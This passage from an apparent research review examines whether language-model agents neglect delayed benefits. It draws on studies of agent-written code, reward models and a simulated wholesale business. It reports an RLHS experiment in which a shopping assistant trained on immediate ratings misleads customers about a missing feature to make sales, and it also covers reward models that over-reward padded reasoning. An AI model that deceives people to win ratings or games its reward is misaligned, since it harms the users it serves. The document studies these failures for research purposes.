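A more direct test gives an agent the same later task on two versions of the code. In *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) removed the contents of functions from real projects and had agents rewrite them. They kept the rewrites that passed the same tests as the human code, then had the same model make a further change to both the human and agent versions. The four models did worse on agent code in 12 of 16 combinations of model and test set, by up to 13.1 percentage points. In 454 cases the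 model succeeded on only one of the two versions, and in 64.3% of those it succeeded on the human code. The researchers ran each case only once, but a split this uneven is unlikely to be due to chance.

In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took sequences of three changes from 50 Python projects. They ran 1,996 later tasks twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the agent's own earlier work.

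| Measure | Agent's own code minus developers' code, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Later task solved | −5.6 |
| Later task solved and all earlier tests still pass | −14.0 |
| Later task solved, where the agent's code already failed an earlier test | −7.6 |
| Later task solved, where the agent's code passed all earlier tests and had not already solved the task | +2.7 |

The last difference is not statistically significant, so working code by an agent was about as easy to build on as the developers' code. The later problems came mainly from faults the agent had left behind. Better checking would have helped later, but the agents could not see the tests, so the results do not show whether they undervalued checking or could not find the faults.

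The two studies partly conflict, since Patel and colleagues found a negative effect even when the code had passed its tests. But traditional measures of complexity mostly failed to explain that effect. Differences in how the code checked its input and handled errors explained it better, and some of these differences may be faults that the tests missed. Neither study follows a project for more than a few changes, so both could miss effects that build up over years.

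### Ratings given before the consequences

Developers often train language models on ratings. People or another model compare two answers, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. Further training then makes the language model more likely to produce answers with a high predicted rating. A rater who has not seen the consequences of an answer has to predict them, and the answer can influence that prediction.

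Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, distinguish two ways to value an answer:

- foresight value: the average benefit over the outcomes that the rater expects after reading the answer
- hindsight value: the average benefit over outcomes from a simulation that does not rely on the answer's claims

An answer that raises false hopes increases the first value but not the second. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution and none of the three on offer has it. An assistant that misleads the customer about this makes a sale and keeps the customer satisfied at least until the television arrives, whereas an honest assistant makes no sale.

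The researchers trained shopping assistants in this setting. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and rated the conversations. The true score was −1 if the customer bought a product without the required feature, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. When the larger model rated conversations immediately, training raised the assistant's ratings, but the true score fell below zero. When the larger model was told whether the product met the requirement before rating, both the ratings and the true score rose.

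The researchers then tested two versions of a Llama 3 8B assistant with 200 people. Participants rated the assistant from 1 to 5, learned whether their purchase met the requirement, and then rated the assistant again.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
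| Buyers who regretted the purchase | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so an immediate rating could not have identified the better assistant. However, because the raters in training were simulated, the experiment does not show how strong the effect would be with human raters. The assistant trained on immediate ratings did what its training rewarded, so the fault lay in the target, as with a website that maximises clicks.

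### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the final answer, which helps with credit assignment. Its training needs a label for every step. As *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) explains, developers can produce labels automatically by having a model finish the solution many times from the same step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. The worth of a step is then:

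share of correct answers when continuing after the step − share when continuing before it

A small benefit is hard to distinguish from noise. Suppose that checking a calculation raises the success rate from 60% to 62%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for matches, detecting this increase takes about 9,300 continuations from each point. Detecting an increase from 60% to 80% takes only about 80.

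Delay is less of a problem because every continuation runs to the final answer. But the label measures how much a step helps the particular model that produces the continuations, rather than the step's value under perfect play. If a step opens up a better method that this model cannot carry through, the step gets little credit.

Some developers instead mark the first wrong step and treat everything after it as wrong. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) notes that this penalises steps that correct the error. The best of the scoring models tested was 98% accurate on solutions without errors and 88% accurate on solutions that contained an error and its correction. For some other models the gap exceeded 50%. This comparison does not show how much of the gap is due to the corrections, because a model that approved every step would be perfectly accurate on the error-free solutions.

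Other tests found that grading models both reject correct steps and accept wrong ones. In *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025), Skywork-PRM-7B identified 93.0% of wrong steps but only 22.7% of correct ones. Math-Shepherd tended to reject correct steps near the start of a solution, as it would if it undervalued early groundwork. But *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that such models often give high scores to plausible wrong steps. In *Stop Summation* (2025), training a language model on the sum of step scores over-rewarded "thinking" steps, so the model produced more of them at the expense of solving the problem. None of these tests compares late benefits with equally large early ones, so they show that step scores are unreliable but not that the scores favour quick results.

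### Branching from the same point

Running many continuations can also show whether a learned score is accurate. *VinePPO* (2024) used 256 continuations per step to check the value network in a common training method for language models. For most of training, the network was hardly better than chance at ranking possible next steps. Its errors apparently grew towards the end of a solution, where the text was less like its training data, so the delay before the final answer was probably not their main cause. *TPPO* (2026) applies the same kind of check to more recent training methods.

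The method can also measure the effect of a single sentence. *Thought Anchors* (2025) compared continuations that kept a sentence with continuations that replaced it with something different. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. But *Thought Branches* (2025) points out that a model may return to the removed idea later. Suppose a plan raises the success rate from 50% to 80%, and the model recreates it in 90% of the continuations that start without it. Those continuations succeed 77% of the time, so the plan appears to add 3 percentage points instead of 30.

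Bansal and colleagues applied branching to a whole business. They restored an earlier run to its state on a morning late in the period, between days 60 and 85, and had the open model Qwen3.8-27B finish the period four times. The table shows these four continuations of the earlier run, which had ended with a loss of $3,632.

| Continuation | Produce ordered in the first three days | Later shortfall | Final result |
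|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,364 kg | 19 kg | −$2,725 |
| Second | 956 kg | 30 kg | −$2,883 |
| Third, which switched off customer protection | 667 kg | 110 kg | −$3,725 |
| Fourth, which ran out of cash | 642 kg | 60 kg | −$3,737 |

Training then made the choices in the first two continuations more likely and those in the other two less likely. On a business it had not trained on, the model switched off customer protection 1.0 times per run instead of 5.8. It mentioned the effects of shortages about as often as before, so training changed its actions more than its diagnosis. Its average result improved by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so this could be chance. The model still lost money, partly because it kept too little stock and relied on expensive emergency purchases.

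### Tests that isolate delay

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) defines a myopic trap as a step that ranks near the top by an immediate score but leads to much worse prospects than another available step, for example by making the answer unreachable. Researchers can identify these traps in an environment small enough to map completely. A failure after such a step therefore cannot be due to an impossible task.

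For larger tasks, a matched control helps show whether an agent has learned from experience. Bansal and colleagues ran each business in a normal version, in which short deliveries did not drive customers away, and a version in which they did. The two looked identical to the agent on the first day. Between days 14 and 88, Claude Fable 5.1 increased its customer protection by 13.2 percentage points in the version with delayed losses, but by 25.6 points in the normal version, so the first increase is not evidence that it learned from those losses. On average, the nine models increased protection by only 1.5 points more when customers could leave, and none showed a clear difference. But Gemini 4 Argon had protected all its customers by day 14 and GPT-6 Astra almost all, so the test could not detect anything they had learned before then.

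The normal version removes the penalty instead of making it immediate. A third version that imposed the same loss the next morning would show whether the agents respond weakly to delayed losses in particular or to losses in general.

### From games to language models

The argument that language-model agents share the blind spots of game programs has five premises:

1. An agent chooses steps from learned tendencies, not from a full calculation of their consequences.
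2. Its training rewards early impressions, or a final result that many steps share.
3. Exploring, checking, taking notes and tidying code cost effort now and bring small or late benefits.
4. Training therefore makes the agent undervalue these steps in a recognisable pattern.
5. Longer reasoning does not correct the pattern.

The first and third premises are plausible, though the coding studies found little benefit from tidiness itself. The second premise leaves out a large part of the training. Unlike AlphaZero, a language model first learns from human writing, which includes much advice about planning and testing. It can therefore correctly describe a delayed benefit without having been rewarded for it. The Gemma model's calculations and the business agents' notes are examples. KataGo's error with encircled groups is different, because its value network evaluates the position itself incorrectly.

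The fourth premise is still only an analogy. Liang and colleagues showed that early ratings can produce misleading answers, and Bansal and colleagues showed that agents often fail to act on late losses, but neither study traced a skipped check or a neglected note to how a model was trained. Agents may not have a stable preference for early rewards. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) used a version of the marshmallow test of self-control and found that the personality in an agent's instructions strongly affected how long it waited.

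The evidence mostly goes against the fifth premise. Schmied and colleagues doubled the space for written reasoning during training, which brought the smallest Gemma model up to the level of one more than four times its size. When Bansal and colleagues added practical advice to the Qwen model's instructions in 24 tests that started on day 60, the share of runs that beat the earlier result rose from 8.3% to 37.5%. Unlike these language models, KataGo can't take written advice, so its judgement of a ring can't be corrected this way.

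Models are also improving quickly, so findings about those of 2024 may not apply to current ones. Replacing Qwen3.6 with Qwen3.8 improved the average result by $2,944 in the same 24 tests. But all 16 models in the business test still finished more than $3,000 behind the scripted expert.

Agents also usually lack a fixed opponent. Unlike the adversaries trained against KataGo, a wholesaler's customers do not search for an agent's weaknesses, so the agent may rarely face the situations it handles worst. But when it neglects a routine step such as restocking, it loses money even if no one exploits the error.
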